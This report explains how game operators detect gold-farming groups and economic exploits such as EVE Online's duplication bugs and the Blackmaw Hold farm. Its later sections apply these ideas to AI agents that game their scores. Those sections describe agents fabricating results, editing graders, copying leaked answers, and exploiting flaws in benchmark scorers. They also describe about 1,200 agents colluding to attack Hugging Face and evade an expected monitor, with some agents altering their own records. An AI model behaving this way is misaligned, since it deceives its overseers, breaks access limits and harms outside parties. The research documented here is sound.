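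- **Farmer:** more than 80% of its transactions are free, it makes at least 20 transactions a month, and it handles at least 5 million gold.
- **Banker:** more than 95% of its transactions are free, it makes at least 50 transactions, and it handles more than 2 million gold.
- **Merchant:** at least 90% of its transactions are free, it is below level 10, and it has a high betweenness centrality.

Farmers and bankers must also never have traded through an agent, an in-game middleman that does not allow free transfers.

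In one month of data, the rules identified 475 farmers, 71 bankers and 9 merchants. To find members the strict rules missed, the researchers added accounts that had logged in from the same block of 256 internet addresses as a known member and traded with the group. This raised the total from 555 to 2,811. Over three months, they found 49 groups of 6 to 590 members. The farmers included people playing by hand as well as bots.

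The evidence that these people were guilty is weaker than Kwon and colleagues suggest. They describe their rules as 100% accurate, partly because the company also considered the characters malicious and none of the players objected to a ban. Zheng found that gold farmers rarely appeal, because they know they broke the rules and expect to lose. But an honest player who has lost interest in the game might not appeal either.

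In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues started from a few randomly chosen banned characters and expanded the group to 692, of whom 601, or 87%, were on the company's ban list. Starting from banned characters raises that percentage, and the test doesn't show how many group members the method missed. The paper's financial estimates are also doubtful, because it values the largest group's assets at over $107,000 in one month, more than all the trade it reports for the whole server in a month.

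### Stars and chains

A trade graph can also reveal groups without a starting list of suspects. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) analysed about 6 million trades in the game Lineage, building a graph for each week. They included warehouses as nodes so they could trace goods that one character left there for another to pick up.

A program then divided the graph into communities, whose members trade much more with one another than with outsiders. On one server with a lot of real-money trading, the researchers sorted these communities by shape and checked what share of their members the company had banned for using bots:

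| Shape of community | Number | Share of all traders | Members banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large network | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Large stars | 19 | 37% | 66% |
| Small stars | 732 | 33% | 23% |
| Chains | 104 | 16% | 11% |
| Players with one or two trading partners | 471 | 4% | 8% |

The large stars therefore contained just over a third of the traders but about 70% of the banned traders. Three-quarters of the characters in them played little, which Lee and colleagues interpret as an attempt to avoid bot detection. These characters still stood out in the trade data because they produced a lot, consumed little and owned little.

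The chains formed because Lineage charges a duty on characters that make more than 40 shop trades in a week. Their members made money by buying goods from other players and reselling them at a profit. When a character reached the limit, it handed all its goods to another, which carried on trading and later handed them back.

Lee and colleagues classify these groups as real-money traders too, but the ban figures don't support that. The company had banned hardly more of their members than of the players in the one very large network, whom the researchers consider ordinary. The bans were for using bots, so they wouldn't identify anyone who traded by hand, and these groups may still be real-money traders. But players may also trade in unusual patterns just to avoid a fee.

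To test whether the stars supplied the black market, the researchers counted weekly trades between suspected sellers and ordinary players. They compared these counts with listings on the two websites that dominated real-money trading in Korea. The correlation was 0.47, while for other kinds of trade it was not significantly different from zero. This is moderate evidence that the trades and listings reflect the same market, though more than three-quarters of the weekly variation remains unexplained. The researchers could not check individual sales because they had no reliable way to match website names to game characters.

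In *Detecting Real Money Traders in MMORPG by Using Trading Network*, Fujita, Itsuki and Matsubara (2011) used trading communities and trade volume together to find real-money traders in logs from a commercial game. Their method was more effective than machine-learning methods that judged each character separately.

### Shared houses and shared movements

Members of a group may also be connected in ways that involve no payment. In EverQuest II, players can own houses and let other characters enter, move items or remove them. In *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues used nine months of these permissions from 2006 to study whom gold farmers trusted. The operator had banned 151 of the 12,667 accounts for reasons related to gold farming.

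On average, the known farmers had permission links with 1.82 other characters, but with only 0.29 other known farmers. Their undetected partners averaged 4.03 links, compared with 2.73 for everyone else. The researchers conclude that farmers avoid trusting one another and rely on well-connected partners who go undetected. The farmers who get caught may be "sacrificial lambs" that the organisation can easily replace.

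Part of this result follows from how the study defined partners. It included every undetected character with a link to a known farmer, and a character with many links is more likely to have such a link by chance. Farmers also did not avoid one another, since they had more than ten times as many links to other farmers as chance would predict. Only 1.2% of the accounts belonged to known farmers, so 1.82 contacts chosen at random would have included about 0.02 farmers. The study still gives operators a good reason to look beyond links between accounts they have already banned, because two farmers may be connected only through a partner nobody has caught.

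Characters with the same owner may also move around the game together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, built a system called BotTRep that finds such characters in the game Lineage W. It needs no examples of known bots:

1. The server records where each character is every minute. BotTRep converts these positions into squares on the map, using large squares for the general area and small ones for detail.
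2. A neural network learns from short stretches of play. It learns to produce similar lists of numbers for two parts of the same character's stretch, and different lists for parts of unrelated stretches.
3. The trained network converts a character's whole day into one such list.
4. A clustering program forms groups of at least four characters whose lists are very similar. It leaves everyone else ungrouped, and the researchers treat those characters as ordinary players.

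The training in the second step matters because characters can teleport. A bot that dies, revives in a distant village and returns to the hunt is still acting with its group, but a stranger who walks past the group is not. The network learns to associate the village with the hunting ground because the same characters keep visiting both.

The researchers tested BotTRep on 26,136 movement records from a week in July 2023, and it placed 928 of them in groups. To check whether each group had one owner, they counted how many unconnected sets of login information, such as internet addresses and devices, its members used. BotTRep's groups averaged 1.0079 sets, or about one extra set for every 127 groups, while the best of three alternative models averaged 1.79. BotTRep finished training in about eight and a half hours, just within the company's nine-hour limit, while the others took more than 24.

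The login check shows that the characters in a group probably had the same owner or household, but not that anyone cheated. A family that hunts together at home could look the same. The number of suspects depends mostly on how similar the researchers require the movements to be. With a looser setting, BotTRep flagged 4,109 records instead of 928, and the average number of login sets rose only to 1.14. The stricter setting therefore probably missed many characters with a common owner, and neither number is an estimate of how many bots the game had. Kim and colleagues leave the decision about each suspect to game masters, who get a colour-coded chart of where the suspect was throughout the day.

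Similar movements would be even weaker evidence against AI agents, because copies of one model working on the same task behave alike by design, whether they farm the score or do the work. Following transfers is more promising because the operator can see who ends up with the reward, for example when several linked wallets in a token scheme pay into one.

### How groups hide their trades

Friends and relatives often give each other gold and equipment, so a single transfer rarely shows whether money changed hands outside the game. According to *PU-Detector* (2024), earlier methods flagged some normal trades because they modelled the relationships between traders too simply. Its system learns from confirmed sales and treats every other trade as unknown rather than innocent. It weights each link in the trade graph by the estimated chance that the trade was a sale. On 33.8 million transaction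 records from 43,217 players, it outperformed the methods it was compared with.

Kwon and colleagues also saw groups adapt to bans by changing their trading patterns and moving their gold to different characters. Fixed rules are easy to evade for anyone who learns them. If a farmer makes one ordinary trade for every two free ones, only 67% of its trades are free, well below the 80% threshold. A banker could escape the rules with a single trade through an agent.

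Farmers can hide payments better in auction houses, the in-game markets where players list goods for anyone to buy, because a payment there can look like a purchase. Zheng describes farmers laundering gold by trading nearly worthless items at inflated prices. For example, a customer who has paid for 500,000 gold could list a common herb at that price, and the seller would buy it. The customer would receive the gold, minus the game's fee, without any free transfer. Kwon and colleagues left trades through shops and agents out of their graph because farming groups did not usually use them, so their method could miss a group that switched to those channels.

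The operator's server still records both sides of an auction sale and can compare the price with what the item normally costs. *Trading Behind-the-Scene* (2021) used three months of transaction logs to find such abuse in a mobile game. The game allowed automatic play, but its designers had tried to make real-money trading impossible. Its gold farming groups had only one role, so there was no separate banker for the operator to target.

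Zheng reports that farmers also sell their labour. A customer pays them through an app such as WeChat or PayPal, hands over a password, and gets the character back at a higher level. No gold passes between accounts, so the sale doesn't appear in a trade graph.

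## How do operators notice an exploit loop or money from nowhere?

Operators can notice both by comparing how much money players hold with how much the game should contain. They can calculate the expected total from the server's records of how much money each rule creates and destroys. A trade graph cannot replace this check because it shows how gold moves between accounts, but not whether the gold should exist. In practice, players have often reported a problem before the operator saw it in its figures.

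### Balancing the books

The money stock is the total amount of in-game money that players hold. Over any period, it should follow a simple rule:

closing stock − opening stock = faucets − sinks

Any difference between the two sides is unexplained. A positive difference means players hold gold that no faucet created, which points to duplicated money. For example, a server can duplicate gold if it crashes during a trade and then restores the giver's old balance but keeps the receiver's new one.

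An exploit loop that runs through a recorded faucet leaves no remainder. If a shop overpays for a sword, the payment goes into the books like any other sale. The operator sees a sudden rise in one faucet instead. Here are both cases in an invented game, in millions of gold:

| | Ordinary month | Duplicated gold | Exploit loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faucet: gold from monsters | 70 | 70 | 70 |
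| Faucet: quest rewards | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Faucet: sales to shops | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Sinks | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,080 |
| Actual closing stock | 1,020 | 1,050 | 1,080 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0 | 30 | 0 |

To find the duplicated 30 million, the operator can apply the same rule to each account. The starting balance plus what the account received, minus what it paid out, should equal the current balance. In the exploit-loop column, the books balance but sales to shops have quadrupled, so the operator would look for the shops, items and accounts behind the extra 60 million.

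These checks cover only money. If a bug duplicates a sword and the owner sells the copy to another player, gold moves between players but the money stock stays the same. To catch the duplication, the operator has to keep similar records for swords.

### EVE Online's monthly accounts

The operator of EVE Online publishes the best-known accounts of this kind. These monthly reports give the amount of ISK, the game's currency, at the beginning and end of the month, and list every faucet and sink. *EVE Economy Update* (2015), by a staff member writing as CCP Quant, set out the method that became their basis. The operator, then called CCP, has since changed its name to Fenris Creations (The Nosy Gamer, *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks*, 2026).

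They also need a third term, because CCP counts only the ISK on active accounts. When a rich player stops logging in, that player's money drops out of the total although no sink destroyed it. The "active ISK delta" is the net effect of players leaving and returning. The Nosy Gamer's *Changes Are Coming To EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report* (2025) explains that it also includes any money CCP's staff remove. According to a member of the game's elected player council, an account counts as active if someone has logged in within the past 90 days.

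The delta can be larger than any real sink. The Nosy Gamer (2025) reported that 69.0 trillion ISK left the economy this way in January 2025, while transaction taxes removed 35.3 trillion. In November 2025, players returning for an expansion brought back 112.2 trillion ISK, about four-fifths of that month's growth in the money stock.

The November accounts also contained a serious mistake, which The Nosy Gamer (2025) found. CCP's chart showed the money stock falling by 4%, which made little sense in a month when the number of players online had risen by about 20%. The blogger opened the data file behind the chart and found a money stock of 2,614.5 trillion ISK, not the 2,379.4 trillion shown, so the stock had grown by 5.5%. For three months the chart had used a closing figure from 30 August.

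The wrong closing figure had also distorted the active ISK delta. This suggests that CCP calculates the delta as what is left after faucets and sinks, without adding up the wallets of players who left or returned. If so, the published figures always balance, and duplicated ISK would look like money brought back by returning players. CCP may keep stricter accounts internally, but an operator can use a remainder as an alarm only if it measures every other term separately.

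Even then, some remainders have innocent causes. According to EVE Online's report for October 2025, its faucet chart and money-supply chart disagreed because they used different data sources.

Sudden rises in a faucet often have innocent causes too. The same report linked a jump in one group of faucets to a seasonal event, and EVE Online's report for April 2025 traced another to a special anniversary item. Total faucets rose 17% in March 2026 but fell back to about February's level in April, according to EVE Online.

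High earnings by a small group are not suspicious in themselves either. On an average day in 2015, only 1.5% of players took part in incursions, which are group battles against computer-controlled invaders. Yet according to CCP Quant's figures, incursions were the third-largest faucet that September, at 8.3 trillion ISK. An operator therefore needs to know what each activity should pay and compare that with what players earn from it.

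### What prices add

A price index follows the cost of a basket of goods over time. CCP updates its indices each month by taking the goods that players bought in the previous month and calculating what the same quantities cost now:

new index = old index × (last month's basket at this month's prices) / (last month's basket at last month's prices)

Suppose players bought 100 ships at 10 gold each and 1,000 rounds of ammunition at 1 gold each, for a total of 2,000 gold. If ships now cost 11 gold and ammunition costs 1.2, the same basket costs 2,300 gold, and an index of 100 rises to 115. CCP renews the basket every month because it keeps adding new products, and a basket from 2004 would leave out much of what players buy today.

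The money accounts miss duplicated goods, but prices can reveal them because extra copies make those goods cheaper. Prices also help show whether players are spending new money. CCP tracks spending more directly with the velocity of ISK, the value of 30 days' trade divided by the money stock. In autumn 2015 it was just under 0.5, so players spent the average ISK about once every two months.

A price index, however, gives a late warning of an exploit loop. It rises only after the farmers spend their gold and sellers notice the extra demand and raise their prices, and the operator then has to wait for the next calculation. The change may also be too small to stand out. The loop in the invented game added about 6% to the money stock, so prices might eventually rise by about 6% if nothing else changed.

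In EVE Online, factors other than the money supply usually change too. The mineral price index fell by about 52% in a year, according to EVE Online's report for February 2026, although the money stock had been growing. In March, every index continued to fall despite the jump in faucets, EVE Online reported. In April, a month of large battles and less mining, the mineral price index rose by 9%.

### How five players printed loyalty points

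In 2012, CCP began giving loyalty points to players who killed an enemy in faction warfare, a part of EVE Online in which rival militias fight one another. Loyalty points are a separate currency that players can exchange for goods. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains how this went wrong. The number of points depended on the value of what the killer destroyed, and the game valued each item at the average price players had paid for it over a certain number of days.

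Players could move that average. If an item was rarely traded, one or two expensive purchases were enough, and a player could make them from their own second character. Invented numbers can illustrate one turn of the loop. A rarely traded ship part really costs 1 million ISK, and the player has ten. The game awards one point for every 10,000 ISK of value destroyed, and each point buys goods worth 1,000 ISK.

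1. The player's second character buys another of these parts from the first for 100 million ISK. Nobody else has bought one recently, so the average price becomes 100 million. The money stays with the player, apart from 2 million in market fees.
2. The first character loads the ten parts onto a ship worth 5 million.
3. The second character, who belongs to the enemy militia, destroys the ship. The game values the parts at 1 billion ISK and pays 100,000 points. (This leaves out the small payout for the ship itself.)
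4. The player exchanges the points for goods worth 100 million ISK.

The turn cost 17 million ISK: 10 million for the parts, 5 million for the ship and 2 million in fees. The profit was 83 million, and the player could start again. With an accurate average price, the same parts would have earned 1,000 points, worth 1 million ISK, and the player would have lost 14 million.

In this example the points are worth a tenth of the recorded value, so players can profit by destroying their own goods once the recorded price is more than ten times the real one, ignoring the cost of the ship and the fees. An operator can break such a loop by awarding fewer points or by keeping the recorded price close to the real one, and CCP chose to work on the price.

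Five players used the loop for about two weeks and then reported it to CCP themselves. In a notice of 21 June 2012, *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*, CCP Navigator (2012) announced that CCP had corrected some average prices by hand and was investigating, and mentioned a forum thread that had exposed the manipulation. CCP then changed the system to prevent large gaps between average and actual prices.

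The players put their gains at 5 trillion ISK. CCP did not publish a total, but Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* reported trillions of ISK worth $175,000.

CCP seized the points and the goods that the players had obtained with them, and promised to return the ISK they had put in. It left their accounts in good standing because they had reported the problem, and the person who made the report received the usual reward. But CCP thought the players should have come forward before using the loop, and that two weeks of "testing" did not entitle them to a profit.

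CCP's chart of all the loyalty points earned in 2012 has an enormous spike for those two weeks, yet CCP describes acting only after the players' report and does not explain why. One likely reason is that the reward was new, so staff had no normal month to compare it with and would have expected the number of points to rise. A list of the highest earners would have been more useful than the total, since five people caused the spike.

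The ISK accounts would not have helped much, because the loop created points rather than ISK. When players exchange points for goods and sell the goods to other players, existing ISK changes hands. An operator that runs several currencies has to keep accounts for each of them.

### Free goods from starbases

The most expensive bug in EVE Online's early years created goods, so it too left the ISK accounts in balance. Players could own starbases, which worked as factories in space. A reactor turned raw materials into more valuable ones, a silo stored the output, and a control tower ran the process once an hour. In *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*, CCP Lilith (2009) presented the company's full investigation and explained the bug.

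To save computing time, the control tower skipped any reactor with nothing feeding it, since such a reactor should produce nothing. But if a player cut the supply links of a running reactor, the tower stopped updating it, and the reactor's record still showed that it had produced something in the last cycle. Based on that record, the silo added another hour's output every hour, although the reactor used no materials.

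CCP learned of this from a player, whose message had waited five days before staff acted on it on 7 December 2008, according to *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (Svarthol, 2008). Staff found 232 reactors in this state at 178 starbases belonging to seven corporations, EVE's player-run companies. They flew to each starbase and destroyed it. CCP eventually banned 134 accounts.

By then the bug was probably four years old. Svarthol confirmed that players could have used it since February 2007 and assumed it dated from the introduction of starbases in November 2004. Players used it on a small scale until 2007, when demand for the materials made it more profitable, and on an industrial scale from about the end of that year.

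CCP's economists could estimate the damage because a reactor's output per hour is fixed. They multiplied that output by each reactor's running time and the average price of the material, then subtracted the cost of running the starbase. This gave 6.7 trillion ISK, 88% of it made by three corporations. CCP put the total at 6 to 12 trillion after allowing for reactors that had already shut down and for higher prices in the past.

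The 6.7 trillion was only about 0.7% of the 964 trillion ISK that players traded on the market in 2008. But the exploiters had concentrated on a few rare materials, and the effect was visible there. From the middle of 2008, the amount of ferrogel traded rose quickly while its price fell, and another advanced material did the same. After the news broke, the price of the Deimos, a ship that requires these materials, rose from around 85 million ISK to about 95 million. Items that did not need them showed no lasting price increase. Prices reacted faster to news of the exploit than they had to the exploit itself, because traders immediately bought up goods they expected to become scarce.

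### Why CCP did not notice sooner

CCP's economists say the growth of the market hid the free goods. Trade in these materials had been rising since 2005, and an expansion in December 2007 increased demand further, so a larger volume looked normal. CCP could see the effect clearly when it plotted the trades of the ten biggest exploiters separately, but by then it already knew who they were. The exploiters also bought expensive items and traded in other minerals to hide where their wealth came from.

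CCP could have caught the problem earlier from player reports. It found two from October 2005 and one from October 2007, all of which staff had treated as isolated faults. One of the 2005 reports led to a formal bug report, which CCP closed because its testers could not reproduce the problem. The 2007 report was correctly filed as an exploit, but nobody opened an investigation. Staff had poor records of what starbases were doing, and they usually packed up the structure and hoped that would fix the problem.

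CCP finally identified the reactors with a simple search for every reactor that reported output but had nothing feeding it. This applies the logic of the money accounts to a factory, since making goods must use up materials. CCP could have run the search years earlier if someone had thought of it and the records were good enough. After the investigation, it promised to monitor individual goods and detect anomalies automatically, where previously it had looked mostly at general trends in markets that interested it.

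Unlike price charts, searches of this kind don't need a normal month for comparison, so they can flag a reactor on the first day it produces something from nothing. But someone has to write a rule for each process in the game, and the programmers who had been sure that an unfed reactor could never produce anything would have seen little reason to check for it.

### The Blackmaw Hold farm

In November 2026, players of World of Warcraft: Forever got rich in Blackmaw Hold, a dungeon for high-level characters. It was a recorded faucet that paid too much. Output Lag's *WoW* (2026) describes how a large group of the dungeon's ordinary monsters dropped the loot of much stronger ones. One player compared the 50 silver from each kill with 5 silver in another dungeon. Mages could gather a whole pack of these monsters and kill them together, and some claimed to earn 160 gold an hour, which would take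 320 kills at 100 silver to the gold.

Players in top guilds reportedly knew about the farm for days and kept quiet. On Monday 16 November, one player published a video of the method, which showed he had restarted the dungeon about 25 times in one afternoon. Blizzard switched off the monsters' loot within hours of the video spreading. The timing suggests the video prompted the fix, although Blizzard may already have been working on one.

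Blizzard also locked the accounts of what it called "a couple hundred players" to stop them from spreading the gold while it investigated. The next day it began removing the gold, including what players had earned by selling the loot to shops, and suspended the worst offenders. Output Lag reports that players described suspensions of one to three days.

An operator's books would show this farm as a rise in loot and shop sales, with no gold unaccounted for. But the game was only two weeks old and players were just reaching the highest level, so both figures should have been rising anyway. That would make the totals hard to interpret, as with CCP's loyalty points. Gold per kill would be more useful, since it could show within a day that one group of monsters yielded ten times as much as similar ones elsewhere.

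A few rich players can corner the market for one rare item long before a price index shows any inflation. Some players argued that a few thousand gold held by a few characters was too little to matter in such a large game, and that may be true of the general price level. But one streamer who had made over 4,000 gold showed on screen that he was about to buy all 238 Arcane Crystals, a rare crafting material, in the auction house for 1,854 gold. Players also worried that anyone who had bought gold for real money could now claim to have earned it in Blackmaw Hold.

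### Where skill ends and exploitation begins

When Blizzard announced the punishments, it wrote that "finding efficient farming spots has always been part of the game" and that most players had paid for their best mounts this way since 2004, according to GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft*. High earnings alone therefore can't be an offence. Repetition alone can't be one either, because players also get richer from ordinary monster hunting by repeating a sequence of permitted actions.

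It helps to ask whether the players did what the reward was for. Loyalty points were supposed to reward fighting other players, and someone who destroys their own ship has not fought anyone. The starbase owners received the output of a factory that used up no materials. Both are clear cases of metric farming. But the Blackmaw players did kill the monsters, which is what the game rewards. They did the right activity and received too much for it, like an AI agent that solves a task whose designers set the points ten times too high.

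Blizzard decided whom to punish based on what players knew and how long they kept farming. Those who ran the dungeon a few times and benefited from the extra loot "did nothing wrong". Blizzard punished players who had recognised that the loot was unintended and had spent a lot of time farming only those monsters. This protects people who stumble on a bug, but it doesn't settle the many cases between a few runs and a few days, and it requires Blizzard to judge what a player was thinking.

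The streamer with the 4,000 gold maintained that the farm was extremely profitable but not a bug, because similar monsters outdoors dropped the same loot. Other players pointed out that he had gone offline to farm and had told viewers he would "abuse" the spot before Blizzard weakened it. Neither fact proves much, because players also keep legitimate farming spots secret to avoid competition, and they expect Blizzard to weaken anything that pays unusually well. The tenfold difference in loot is better evidence, since an experienced player would have noticed it quickly.

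CCP's decision in 2012 relied less on the players' intent. Market manipulation is legal in EVE Online, as Engadget pointed out, so the five players could argue they had just traded cleverly. CCP answered that a system that lets players print loyalty points is an exploit, even if they have to put in some ISK to start it. An operator can check for this in its logs by comparing what went into each round of the loop with what came out. The same test would not settle the Blackmaw case, because any good hunting spot yields more gold than a player puts in, and Blizzard still has to decide how much is too much.

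## How do AI agents farm their scores?

AI agents farm their scores much as players farm gold. They fake a result, inflate the measurement, or do something easier than the task. Unlike players, some agents can also edit the scorer, because it runs on the machine they are working on.

### Eight kinds of reward hacking

*Aligning Autoresearch* sorts the reward hacking in AI research tasks into eight kinds. In these tasks, an agent might have to train a small model or speed up an existing one, and a program scores the result. The examples below come from agents' runs on two existing sets of research tasks.

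| Kind | What an agent did | Nearest counterpart in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wrote fake result files that reported a perfect score | Duplicated gold, which no faucet created |
| Altering the grader | Edited the scoring program to keep the best of several runs instead of their average | None |
| Leaked answers | Added the test data to the data it trained its model on | A bot that reads the game's memory to find things the screen doesn't show |
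| Omission | Reported the best saved version of its model when the task required the final one | None |
| Easier substitute | Replaced the model required for the evaluation with a smaller one | Killing one's own second character for points meant to reward battles with enemies |
| Skipping the work | Presented saved predictions from earlier methods as a new method | EVE Online's reactors that delivered goods without using materials |
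| Overfitting | Forced its answers to match the known mix of answers in the test | A bot that follows a recorded route because monsters reappear in the same places |
| Exploiting the measurement | Returned dummy text while the scorer was timing how fast a model writes | Pushing up an item's average price before destroying it for loyalty points |

The dummy text raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Overfitting is the weakest match in the table, because a bot on a fixed route actually kills the monsters.

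Two kinds of score farming have no counterpart in games because players can't rewrite the rules on the operator's server or leave their losses out of the activity log. An isolated grader like the one Cole and colleagues used gives operators of AI agents much the same protection, provided it works from complete records.

The list doesn't show how common each kind is. In the researchers' first experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks were of only a few kinds, such as fabrication and picking the luckiest of several runs. So only 41 of the 169 cheating runs in the final collection, HackBench, happened naturally. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert a hack into the record of a real run.

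### How many tests reward cheating

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scorer. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many benchmark tasks an agent can pass by cheating. The researchers took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced at least one hack on 395 of the tasks. The researchers then tried harder on those 395 and confirmed 331 as hackable, which is 18% of the original set.

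Their dataset contains 3,632 cheating runs on these tasks by three models. In 62% of them, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but had no real content, in 29% it made up the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or altered programs on the system. (A run can count in more than one group.) The most common method is among the simplest, because the agent doesn't have to tamper with anything if the tests check too little.

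These agents were told to cheat, so the dataset shows what the scorers let through, not what agents do by default. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163.

A flaw in a benchmark's shared scoring system is worse than a flaw in one task because it can expose every task at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark, find its weak points and write a program that exploits them. The program may use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the test. BenchJack found 219 separate flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

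One of the nine benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix 500 real software bugs. The scorer runs its tests in the same place as the agent's files, so a nine-line file from the agent was enough to turn every result into a pass.

Both studies examined Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed hacks for 14 of them, while BenchJack's exploit worked on almost all. The counts differ because Bercovich and colleagues collected flaws in individual tasks, whereas BenchJack attacked the scoring system the tasks share. Even if an operator repaired the 14 tasks, an agent could still pass the benchmark without doing any work.

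BenchJack's results are an upper limit, since a perfect score on a leaderboard would attract attention. Real cases are less extreme. Wang and colleagues describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's history. If it would have failed those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

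### How often agents cheat unprompted

Measured rates of reward hacking range from about 1% to more than 70%. Some of the highest come from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026), in which the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. AI judges read each run and confirmed reward hacking only if the record showed a concrete method, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the score.

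On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, the results changed sharply from one model to the next:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Typically, the agent looked up the official solution, which the benchmark had left in the software's version history. The recent drop doesn't prove that the newest models behave better, because agents in some tests could reach that history or the internet more easily than in others, and Luo and colleagues did not correct for this. Their method also produces high figures, because it counts a task as hacked if any of a model's passing attempts on it was a hack.

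*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, each with an opportunity to cheat, and found overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra again scored 0% on software repair. But on mathematical research, where it was supposed to find a proof independently, it looked for an existing one 90% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that didn't cheat on one kind of work will be honest on another.

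CheatBench probably overstates how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because every task contains a temptation to cheat. Its definition of cheating is also broad. In many tasks, the ban on outside help is implied only by the setting, such as a job interview, and some people would call looking at an available file resourceful. Phan and colleagues found that adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it.

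Cole and colleagues found attempted cheating in 1.3% of runs, at the other end of the range. Access to the scorer may explain part of the gap. Luo and colleagues cite work by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's o3 model hacked 30.4% of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see how the first benchmark calculated scores. An operator therefore has to measure how often agents cheat on its own tasks.

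### The ExploitGym incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents worked together to fool a scorer. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a secret text, called a flag.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that 30–40% of the ExploitGym programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

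OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another there. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about the scorer.

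The agents soon learned to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking the program. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI was not using. Expecting a monitor made cheating much more work for them but did not stop them from trying.

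The agents divided this work. One agent, which had enough budget left to keep running for a long time, sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents studied the scorer, others tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others looked for ways to make a flag appear legitimate. Many passed on parts of their assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents also altered parts of their own records.

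Several experiments could ruin the score of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer had to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget, but it appears to have gone ahead for the sake of the other agents.

Many volunteers sacrificed less than it sounds, because they believed the calculated flag in their records had already spoiled their chances. One agent that still hoped to pass was more careful. It was the first to propose a way to send back information about the scorer, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

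A gold farming group also has coordinators and expendable members. Farmers hand their gold to a banker, but an agent cannot transfer its score to anyone. The ExploitGym agents passed on information instead, so an operator looking for such a group would have to trace messages the way a game operator traces payments.

Wijk and colleagues are more certain about the scale of the exchange than about the agents' reasons. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also don't know whether the agents would have succeeded, since many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Something external had probably shut them down.

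### How one agent's shortcut spreads to others

A shortcut can also spread among agents that exchange no messages, if they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

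In the team experiments, an agent could open a file containing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one test was wrong, the program accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams whose files filled up as the agents worked. The comparison could therefore exaggerate the file's influence, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may well have tempted its teammates too.

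Experiments with planted files avoid this problem. In these experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The effect is still large, but GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate is much higher than 4%. Most of that starting rate is explained by a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When the file was empty or absent, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they had read that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 if they had not.

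Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat at all. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

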